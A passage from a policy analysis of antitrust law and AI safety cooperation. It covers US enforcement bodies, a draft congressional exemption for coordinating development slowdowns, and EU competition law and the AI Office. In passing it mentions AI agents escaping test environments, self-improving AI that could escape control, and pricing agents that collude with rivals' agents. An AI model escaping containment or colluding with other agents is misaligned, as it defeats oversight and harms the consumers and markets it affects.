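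Kanter's second point supports warnings about attacks and probably common tests. It doesn't help with an agreement on the pace of development, since the dispute is about whether such an agreement counts as legitimate safety work. Khan's point is also incomplete, because although an authority can punish a developer for a dangerous product, a developer that is hurrying because it fears its rivals will slow down only if it fears the punishment more.

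Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General and third-ranking official of the Justice Department, was the most welcoming. By September he was also running the department's antitrust work. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that on 17 September he offered to meet anyone from a frontier developer who had a concern. He said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover threats from AI. New guidance would help with technical warnings, but Mondaq notes that the existing 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace or release dates.

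Woodward also said that no company had asked for a meeting, but Law360 reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both reports can be true, because Woodward was describing contacts with the Justice Department up to 17 September. The companies may have approached the department after that date, or "federal regulators" could mean the FTC or another agency. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the senators' attempt in mid-September, so Congress was involved by then, though this doesn't prove that a developer had asked them to make it.

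A developer might also have good reasons to avoid Woodward's office. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said that the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, so OpenAI had little to ask for. A company that wanted a waiver would have to describe its plans to the people who might prosecute it, either in a meeting or in a request for a business review letter.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

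On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that this consumer protection investigation concerned "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers. Section 5 bans such acts separately from unfair methods of competition, and the FTC can act on them against a single company. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguished the investigation from the agency's earlier study of AI partnerships.

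The FTC's inquiry began before the pacing proposal. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates it to the summer. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to the list and, citing an Axios source, reports that the FTC also plans to question the companies' top executives. On 30 October the law firm Baker Botts still described that testimony as expected. None of these reports mentions a charge against either company.

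The investigation could give developers a reason to be careful on their own. If a company advertises that its agents stay inside their test environment and they don't, the FTC can accuse it of deception. The agency's power over unfair acts is broader, but it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. That test fits a customer whose agent leaks her files better than it fits a small chance of a disaster that mostly harms people who aren't customers. Ferguson doesn't want to expand the agency's role much either. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing in April that the FTC should use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud.

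The documents might still give the FTC's competition staff a lead on collusion. A developer's file on the July attack, for example, could include messages to rivals about what they should all do next. But any such lead would be incidental, because the reported demands don't cover agreements among developers.

### The two Super Intelligence bodies

The Trump administration created two bodies with almost the same name in autumn 2026. Neither deals only with machines more intelligent than people. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in specified official material.

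Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and Ferguson is a vice chair. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), its tasks include considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. It first met in the last week of October. CBS News describes its role as coordinating with the federal government and talking to consumers, public interest groups and others, so it looks more like a policy committee than an enforcer.

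Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which the Department announced on 5 November. Its co-chairs are Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. The trade publication MeriTalk lists the Antitrust Division among the task force's members, along with the FBI, the civil, criminal, national security and fraud divisions, the Solicitor General's office and a committee that advises the attorney general.

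The Task Force can influence a collusion case even if it did not bring it. It sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends priorities and acts as the Department's main contact with the White House Force. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, if the Task Force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle. The process should not slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency, such as when someone might destroy evidence.

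A National Law Review analysis of the memorandum found no express requirement that prosecutors get the Task Force's approval. It still predicts that the notices will slow investigations, and points out that companies' lawyers can also argue their case to the Task Force. If the Antitrust Division wanted to sue over a pacing agreement, the national security staff could argue that the agreement protected the country, or that it helped China, before a judge heard the case. Such coordination is useful if the Division lacks technical knowledge about the danger, but it is a problem if it lets a political preference end a sound case.

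On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance from the Task Force on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crimes, and a good one can lead prosecutors to reduce the charges or bring none. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the nine-page memo. Prosecutors will ask what a company's AI is permitted to do, how the company tracks risks and how management learns of incidents. The memo creates no new duties, and in it the Department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI.

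Neither Smalley's account nor the Department's announcement mentions agreements or information sharing among competitors. That is not very surprising, because the Antitrust Division has its own compliance guidance. DLA Piper notes that the November 2024 version covers AI and algorithmic pricing. The previous administration released that version in its last weeks, but the firm reads Glad's May speech as a sign that the current leadership has kept the same priorities.

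Two passages in the December memo could still matter if a developer's pricing agent learned to collude. Under the first, unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make the company criminally liable, and under the second, telling the system to "follow the law" isn't enough to show that a compliance programme works. A company that ignored repeated signs that its agent was exchanging prices with a rival's agent would be in a much worse position than one that caught the exchange early and reported it.

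### Whether federal enforcement is independent

The Antitrust Division has changed leaders repeatedly. Gail Slater left after less than a year, and Assefi succeeded her as acting head. By September Woodward held the post along with his other duties. Semafor reported that Slater lost her job after lobbyists bypassed her team to press for an end to the case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. Assefi, whose Division settled that case, said the settlement was something to be "very proud" of and that he was happy to meet anyone with his staff present.

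The Division has always been part of the executive branch, so a president may replace its head and set its priorities. Companies might therefore use political contacts to get outcomes that the lawyers on the case wouldn't agree to. Frequent changes of leadership make this easier, because a new head knows less about each investigation and may have less reason to defend it. These changes don't prove that it has happened in any matter involving frontier developers.

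Congress gave the FTC more protection, with up to five commissioners on fixed terms and no more than three from one party. Trump fired the Democratic commissioners, and Democratic senators pressed Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Mark Meador about the firings at a hearing on 15 April 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), prepared for that hearing, opens by presenting the agency's work as part of the "Trump-Vance Administration's achievements". In September, Ferguson said the president would set AI policy for the federal government.

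Ferguson's seat on the White House Force lets a sceptic about exemptions take part in officials' discussions of them, but it also makes the head of a formally independent agency a junior partner in a group that the Director of National Intelligence leads. The October subpoenas suggest that the seat hasn't made the FTC passive. They are weak evidence of independence, though, because both Trump and Ferguson had said that the government would enforce existing law strictly. A competition case against an arrangement that the White House liked would be stronger evidence.

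On 29 September several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Baker Botts, they promised to meet regularly, set safety standards and submit to internal and external audits. The accord is voluntary, and a president's approval doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In 1940, in the judgment behind the per se rule, the Supreme Court held that officials who knew of a price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it could not give it immunity. But in practice, enforcers who answer to the president are unlikely to sue over meetings he asked for, so if those meetings went beyond safety, someone else would probably have to act.

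### States and private plaintiffs as a check

The Live Nation case is the best evidence that others will act. A group of states refused to join the Justice Department's settlement, went to trial and in April 2026 won a jury verdict that the company had broken antimonopoly law. Assefi himself called the verdict "a great and historic outcome".

In February the two federal agencies asked for advice on new guidelines for collaboration among competitors, to replace the ones they had withdrawn. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed special exceptions for particular industries. They wanted courts to examine each collaboration's facts, and argued that a restraint isn't ancillary merely because it accompanies a lawful project. On that view, developers could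 not defend a cap on training just by attaching it to a joint testing laboratory.

A state case against frontier developers would be harder than Live Nation, however, where the states continued a case that federal lawyers had already investigated and filed. The states might have to build a case against frontier developers from nothing, and those companies have enormous legal budgets. According to a National Law Review article on recent state cases, some states now hire private law firms to make up for limited resources. The same article says the Justice Department wants states to help with local matters. On 29 October the department praised states for settling cases over two mergers of asphalt businesses and said it would concentrate on mergers with regional or national effects.

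The Justice Department also has a unit that challenges state AI laws. Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* traces it to an executive order of December 2025, and the new Task Force has absorbed it. The unit mainly threatens states that regulate AI directly. A state attorney general who sues under the Sherman Act, or under a state competition law that applies to every industry, faces much less risk of a challenge. States can also sue under consumer protection law, as eight did against OpenAI in mid-October.

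Private plaintiffs are faster. Subscribers had sued four developers within a week of Amodei's essay (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), while Woodward was still waiting for someone to request a meeting. Private plaintiffs also don't depend on a president's goodwill, and they have a financial reason to persist. But they can't search an office or offer leniency, and a judge may dismiss their claim before they see any internal documents. A plaintiff seeking triple damages also has no duty to consider whether the agreement makes anyone safer. Mondaq warns that aggressive private suits might punish companies for safety measures that federal officials would accept.

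Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs mainly check federal enforcers who do too little. If the Justice Department ignored a price cartel because its members were politically useful, California could still sue them. If federal officials brought a weak case against a developer because they disliked its views on regulation, neither California nor a subscriber could make them drop it. The developer would have to rely on the court, and might spend a year handing over documents before it ruled.

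## Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions for safety cooperation

A developer can seek permission before it cooperates with a rival, rather than leave a court to decide whether the cooperation is lawful. Agencies can offer assurances about their own enforcement, but only a statute can stop states and private plaintiffs from suing or limit what they can recover.

| Instrument | Who grants it | What it covers | Does it bind states and private plaintiffs? | Position in early December 2026 |
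|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Cooperation among competitors in general | No, though a judge may find them persuasive | Withdrawn in December 2024, apparently without a replacement so far |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Justice Department and FTC | Technical information about cyber threats | No, though a judge may find it persuasive | Still in use; an update was under consideration in September |
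| Business review letter | Justice Department, on request | One proposed arrangement | No | Available |
| FTC advisory opinion | FTC or its staff, on request | One proposed arrangement | No | Available |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress; companies notify both agencies to get its full protection | Joint research, some joint production, standard-setting bodies | Partly. They can still sue, but under the rule of reason and often without triple damages. | In force |
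| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Congress | Exchange of cyber threats and defences | Yes, within its scope | Uncertain, because Congress has renewed it only for short periods |
| Full exemption for AI safety | Congress | Whatever the statute lists | Yes, if the statute covers state law too | Proposed, not enacted |

### Guidelines, statements and letters

The Justice Department and the FTC issued their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors in April 2000. The guidelines covered joint research, production, purchasing and marketing, and included safe harbours called "safety zones". As Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The leading AI developers could never have met that condition as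 a group. Another zone, for research, applied if at least three independent rivals could still do comparable work. If five companies lead the field, two of them could have researched safety together within this zone, but adding a third would have put all three outside it. Neither zone covered conduct that is illegal per se.

The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in its last weeks. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies said that the guidelines no longer reflected the case law and relied on outdated methods of analysis. The agencies did not replace them. Ferguson dissented at the time and later, as chairman, said the withdrawal was "made entirely out of spite and resentment", in a statement in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*.

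The agencies opened a public inquiry with that release on 23 February 2026. They asked which subjects and technologies needed guidance, gave information sharing and algorithmic pricing as examples, and set a deadline of 24 April. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security cooperation. Anthropic had asked regulators for something similar well before it asked for a waiver. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines, and the agencies do not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

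Several of the Chamber's experts wanted the safety zones restored. A new zone based on market share would again exclude frontier developers, however harmless their project. One expert suggested that guidance on information sharing should set standards without fixed numbers. This would suit frontier AI better, because what developers tell each other matters more than how large they are.

In their 2014 cybersecurity statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical material such as threat signatures. The same reasoning would cover a developer's warning that AI agents have found a way out of a test environment, but not the date of its next release. Mondaq points out that such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, though courts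 may take it into account in state and private cases.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the plan and hands over the relevant documents, and the Antitrust Division may also question customers and competitors. The Division then says whether it currently intends to sue, or declines to say. It publishes the request and its answer. It can still sue later if the arrangement turns out to harm competition. An FTC advisory opinion works much the same way. The Commission can withdraw an opinion, but it won't proceed against a company for what the company did in good faith before the withdrawal.

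According to ProMarket, most requests for business review letters concern joint ventures or the sharing of business information. Its article on Project Glasswing recommends the procedure as a safeguard for that consortium. A good precedent dates from 2000, when the Department told an electricity industry research institute by letter that it would not challenge a programme for exchanging information about cyber threats. The 2014 statement drew on that letter.

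The procedure has two weaknesses for frontier developers. The Department reviews only proposed conduct, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not get a letter for talks they have already held. It also takes weeks or months, which is too slow for an incident like the one in July. A letter would suit a standing arrangement, such as a common test or a channel for warnings. The Department would probably decline to give the companies the assurance they wanted for a joint cap on training.

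### Two statutes that already help

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, when American manufacturers were worried about Japanese competitors, and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It gives a qualifying joint venture two protections under federal and state law. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins recovers only the actual loss. Subscribers who had lost $480 million would get that amount plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages of $1.44 billion.

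Holland & Knight call this protection partial. It is limited by the statutory definition of a joint venture, which covers joint research but generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. Four developers that built a shared testing laboratory would qualify. If each also promised to stop training its own models, that promise would probably fall outside the definition and lose both protections. An industry standards body of the kind Hassabis has proposed could limit its own exposure to triple damages by notifying the agencies, but the Act doesn't extend that limit to the competitors who take part in the body's work.

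The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further but covers a narrower field. Companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes do not violate federal antitrust law, or state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans. Developers could use it to share traces of an attack by runaway agents, since such an attack is a cyberattack regardless of who started it, but not to share the discovery that a model can help design a biological virus.

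It is unclear whether the Act is still in force. Congress left a renewal out of the defence bill for 2026, and MeriTalk reported that the Act was then due to expire on 30 January 2026. A spending law in February extended it only to 30 September. Congress may have renewed it since, but a developer would have to check before relying on it, and should not make a permanent channel depend on a law that needs repeated renewal.

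### The exemption in the defence bill

Lawmakers were working on an AI exemption months before Amodei asked for one. On 17 September Gold reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in the year in the annual defence policy bill, to which Congress often attaches other measures. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, appear to have led the effort. According to Gold's headline, senators only "sought" to add the exemption, which suggests that it was later dropped.

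A detailed text survives from the House side. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is a draft of 18 June by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, apparently for the House version of the defence bill. It would exempt two kinds of conduct:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance, in good faith, to deal with a listed AI security risk.
2. They could coordinate strategies to reduce such risks by delaying or limiting the training, testing, release or use of AI, if they first gave the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

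The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, self-improvement that could lead to any of these, and the theft or copying of models in certain circumstances.

The second part goes well beyond a "narrow" permission to talk. Under Latta's draft, the four developers that want to cap their training compute for six months would notify the two agencies that self-improving AI might escape control, and could then begin without approval. The draft sets no maximum length for a delay. If subscribers sued, the developers would have to prove that they had probably acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, though the draft treats a purpose as exclusive even if an insubstantial part of the use of the information serves other ends. Because the exemption is an affirmative defence, which the companies must raise and prove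 once someone sues, it might not spare them a year of handing over documents.

The draft protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but it does not say outright, as it should, that the agreed delay is lawful. Latta presumably meant the delay to be lawful, since the companies must describe the restriction they propose. A plaintiff would still argue that Congress had exempted only providing or exchanging information or assistance.

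Customers might never learn that companies had agreed to a delay, because the draft exempts the notices from public disclosure. The Attorney General or the FTC could seek an injunction, and could end the protection by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith or were unreasonably harming competition. The draft sets no procedure for that determination, so an administration could threaten to expose a developer it disliked to triple damages while leaving alone a cartel it favoured. State attorneys general would receive no notice, even though the draft uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law and so also applies to state law.

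Latta also copied most of the 2015 Act's list of forbidden conduct, but he applied it only to the first kind of conduct and left out exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans. The omission makes sense, because companies can hardly coordinate a delay without revealing their plans. But it would also let rivals share the information that competition lawyers most want them to keep from each other.

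On 23 July Schiff, Banks, Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it mainly as protection against foreign companies that copy American models. It too creates an affirmative defence, and a release on Capitol Releases calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing information about threats and coordinating defences. These descriptions emphasise slowing development much less than Latta's June draft did.

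As of late July, the Senate bill, S. 5105, was with the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The American Institute of Physics listed one Republican co-sponsor for the Senate bill in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), and five Republicans and four Democrats for the House version, H.R. 9914.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The defence bill is one last chance to pass such measures this year, since lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to it in November. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. Schiff will be in the majority, so a new version of the threat-sharing bill has a sponsor. A bill letting developers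 slow down together looks harder to pass.

### Why encouragement is not immunity

The broad exemption that AI companies were seeking by October would have to come from Congress, because official approval gives no immunity. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the judgment behind the per se rule, when it restored the criminal convictions of a group of oil companies. In the mid-1930s, small Midwestern refiners with nowhere to store their surplus gasoline were selling it for whatever they could get. The large companies each bought the surplus of one or more of these refiners to keep prices up.

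The companies pointed out that federal officials had known about the buying programme and had wanted a steadier market. The Court replied that Congress had required formal government approval for immunity under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and that these companies had never obtained that approval. Congress has since created other formal routes, including voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

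The White House Accord of 29 September has no such statute behind it. According to Baker Botts, the signatories promised four layers of control: internal controls over dangerous capabilities, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. A company can adopt all four by itself and still compete as hard as before, so these promises carry little antitrust risk.

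The promises to meet regularly and set safety standards are riskier. A standard for what an auditor should examine would resemble a common test, which is probably lawful. If the signatories used a meeting to agree how long each would wait before releasing a model, the President's attendance would not make that agreement legal. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that does not affect a subscriber's right to sue.

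Legal liability can also outlast a president's goodwill. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue and federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. Prosecutors under the next president could therefore bring charges over an agreement reached at an accord meeting in late 2026.

The accord might still help a developer defend itself. If all the signatories hired outside auditors in the same month, each could say it was keeping a public promise to the government, which is a more natural explanation than a secret agreement. But the accord wouldn't explain why they all postponed their models in the same month, if they did, because the accord Baker Botts describes includes no commitment to postpone.

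### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption point out that the public gets most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster, while the company alone pays triple damages and trial costs. Felstead repeated his warning about deterrence in Lawfare in March 2026, adding that even a perceived risk can stop a cautious company from cooperating. Guidance doesn't fully solve this problem, because private parties can still sue.

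In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the July bill, arguing that antitrust law should not deter legitimate work on AI security. Tim Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill when it was introduced.

PYMNTS reported that opponents fear an exemption would strengthen the industry's largest companies. This could happen under Latta's draft, which any two companies could use without having to admit a smaller rival to the talks or consult one before choosing a standard. The largest developers could agree on a test that suits their own models, wait until all those models pass, and then present the test to regulators as the industry's consensus.

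An exemption could avoid part of that problem if it opened the talks to smaller developers, required the notices to be published and expired after a few years. A more basic objection would remain, which is that once Congress exempts an agreement to slow down, subscribers can no longer challenge it merely because it lasts too long or covers too much. They must rely on an agency to object.

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether existing law could deal with a safety-motivated slowdown or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was that they needed guidance but no exemption. One contributor thought the best policy was regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that their incentives would not protect the public. Another thought technology would soon make a rule written by Congress obsolete,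 whereas an agency can amend its guidance. Only one contributor seemed open to an exemption, and would have accepted guidance instead.

The panel is useful but limited evidence. The Chamber does not name the contributors or say how many there were, and a business lobby picked them, although they include former senior enforcers from several administrations. They are competition lawyers, who have long disliked exemptions in any industry, and a panel of safety researchers might have answered differently. Even so, it is striking that experts chosen by a business lobby showed little enthusiasm for a measure that some of the country's largest technology companies want.

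An agency can interpret an exemption that Congress has enacted, as the FTC did for workers' organising in January 2025, but according to Mondaq it cannot create a new one. Better guidance could therefore make developers more confident about sharing warnings and tests, but it could not legalise a cap on training that a court would condemn.

### Has legal fear stopped a safety project?

The case for an exemption depends partly on the claim that fear of antitrust law has prevented useful safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the harm lies mostly in work that never happens because companies narrow, delay or abandon projects. That may well be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

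Its main example is a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The two companies tested only models that were already public, and the March article in Lawfare suggested that antitrust concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased ones. A simpler explanation is that an unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a rival that tested it for a week would learn roughly what it can do and when it will go on sale. Most companies would refuse that even if the law allowed it. Antitrust advice may also have played a part, but nobody has published any.

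The supporters whom the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) quoted in July don't name a cancelled project either. One of them, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that companies without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If legal risk is partly an excuse, removing it would show which companies were willing to share, but it might not make the others share.

Yet fear of the law has clearly not stopped developers from cooperating altogether, although they might have shared more without that fear. Since April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have worked together against model copying, and by September they had been discussing safety for weeks, all without an exemption. Miller likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

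An agreement on pace is different because it is probably unlawful. If so, a lawyer who advises against a joint cap on training is describing the law correctly, and a developer that follows the advice hasn't been deterred from anything legal. Calling this a "chilling effect" confuses the complaint that uncertainty deters lawful cooperation with the complaint that the law prohibits slowdowns. Congress could clarify which cooperation is lawful without deciding whether to permit slowdowns.

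Anthropic or OpenAI could provide better evidence by describing one project that its lawyers stopped, without publishing the legal advice. With little effort, the agencies could also test whether legal uncertainty is holding developers back by updating the 2014 statement to cover AI threats and joint testing. If developers then began to test one another's unreleased models, that would suggest legal uncertainty had been an obstacle. If they still refused, secrecy and rivalry would be more likely reasons, and an exemption for sharing information would probably change little.

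## The European Union and the United Kingdom

American developers sell the same models in Europe, where an exemption from Congress would not protect them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Commission cannot give them a waiver. Until 2004, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could exempt them under what is now Article 101(3). Since then, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and defend them if an authority disagrees. Britain kept most of these rules after it left the EU, and its ministers also have a power of exemption that the Commission lacks.

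### Who takes a case in the EU

Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission's competition department and the national competition authorities can all apply Article 101. A 2004 Commission notice explains which of them should act. A national authority is well placed if an agreement mainly affects competition in its own country and the authority can gather the evidence and end the infringement there. The Commission is particularly well placed if the agreement affects more than three member states or raises a new question. If two developers rigged their bids to supply chatbots to French hospitals, the French authority would probably take the case. A pacing agreement would delay the same models in all 27 member states and raise a question that no authority has decided, so it would almost certainly go to the Commission.

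A national authority must inform the Commission when it starts to investigate, and again at least 30 days before it prohibits an agreement. Once the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authorities can no longer apply Article 101 to the case. No American enforcer can take a case away from the others like this. Customers can still sue in national courts, but they recover their actual loss with interest, not triple damages.

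This division may change. In February 2026 Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, said she wanted to address "the risk of fragmented competition law enforcement", according to Bonini (2026), in *Competition*. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* put the expected changes to Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026. Member states' governments would have to approve them in the Council, so this division probably still applied in early December.

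### The competition department and the AI Office

The AI Office is also part of the Commission, but it belongs to the department for digital policy. It supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the AI Act of 2024. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

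| | Competition department | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Can demand | Documents and answers to questions. It can search offices without warning, and private homes with a judge's permission. | Technical documents and information. It can test the model itself and ask for access to the source code. |
| Can order | An end to the agreement, with temporary measures in urgent cases. It can also make a company's promises binding. | Compliance with the Act, measures against a serious risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. It can also make a developer's promises binding. |
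| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | 1 percent of turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover | The same as for breaking the main rules |

A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €5 billion for a cartel and up to €1.5 billion for a breach of the AI Act. If it refused to hand over documents, the AI Office could fine it up to €1.5 billion, while the competition department could fine it up to €500 million and add up to about €7 million for each day of delay. But the AI Office can request only what it needs to apply the AI Act, not evidence of collusion.

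The Office also has less control over early development than its power to recall a model might suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argues that Europe had already made much of Amodei's proposal law in August 2025. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, counters that internal research models and tests before a product reaches the market generally fall outside the Act. This gap matters because a developer can use an unsold model for months to build its successor. The AI Office could take a dangerous model off the European market, but it probably could not order a developer to stop training one.

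The Digital Markets Act adds a third set of rules, for "gatekeepers", companies that run very large platforms. It covers services such as search engines, cloud services and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for AI models. It is mainly useful against a company that uses one strong product to push another, such as a search engine that favours its owner's chatbot. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or up to 20 percent for a repeated breach. The Act's duties apply to each company separately, so they don't replace the law on collusion. Mayer Brown reads the Commission's first review of the Act, published in May 2026, as a sign that enforcement will tighten.

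### Whether the AI Office must report signs of collusion

Article 74(2) of the AI Act seems to connect safety supervision to competition law. Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check AI products on the market, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once a year, they must report to the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities anything they have found that may be of interest for applying EU competition rules.

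The duty doesn't appear to reach general-purpose models. Article 74 covers AI systems, meaning finished products, while under Article 88 only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The rules for those models contain no similar duty to report. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it is a finished product that OpenAI built on its own model. Article 75 of the original Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these products, but doesn't specify whether the Office also takes on the duty to report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the Office the sole supervisor of such products, which would leave national authorities with even less to report about frontier developers.

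Yet the AI Office is probably the European body most likely to notice a coordinated slowdown. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be long before training ends. If four developers that usually sent several notifications a year all stopped sending them in the same spring, the Office would see the pattern before any customer did.

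The Act is less clear about what the Office could do with that observation. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but doesn't say whether one department may pass it to another. In 1992, the Court of Justice considered whether Spain's competition authority could use documents the Commission had collected from Spanish banks in a case of its own. It ruled that the authority couldn't use them as evidence, but could rely on what it had learned from them to open an inquiry. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could alert the competition department, which would then have to demand the documents itself. The competition department has less freedom to share information in return, because Regulation 1/2003 restricts the use of its documents to the purpose for which it collected them.

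The competition department and the AI Office would also need each other's expertise. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice let the German competition authority consider whether the company had broken data protection law, but required it to cooperate with the data protection authorities and respect their decisions. The competition department could likewise ask the AI Office whether a delayed model was really dangerous.

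### Clearing a safety agreement in the EU

A company checking whether its own agreement is lawful usually starts with the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines of June 2023, which explain how Article 101 applies to cooperation between competitors. The guidelines don't bind national authorities or courts, though both tend to take them into account.

The chapter on standards would help developers that want a common safety test. A standard normally doesn't restrict competition if all competitors can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A shared test for hacking ability could meet all four conditions. If the developers also promised to withhold every model that failed, they would fall outside this safe harbour because compliance would no longer be voluntary.

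The rules on information exchange are stricter. The Guidelines treat it as a restriction by object when competitors exchange confidential plans for future prices, output, or product features that matter to customers. A developer that tells a rival how well its unreleased model writes code takes a serious risk, even in a meeting about safety. The Guidelines suggest giving sensitive data to an independent third party or to a "clean team", whose members take no part in commercial decisions. At an AI company, the people who understand a dangerous ability may be the same people who plan the next model, so a clean team could be hard to staff.

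The events of September closely match a passage in the Guidelines. A company that makes a truly public announcement usually isn't colluding, but the Guidelines warn that an authority may find a concerted practice if competitors respond with announcements of their own, because they may be using the exchange to work out what each will do.

Constantin writes that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since the general rules on standards offer similar comfort, but the sustainability rules do allow something more. They let the members of an agreement bind themselves to a standard, on six conditions:

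1. The procedure is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that don't want to join don't have to comply.
3. Members may go further than the standard requires.
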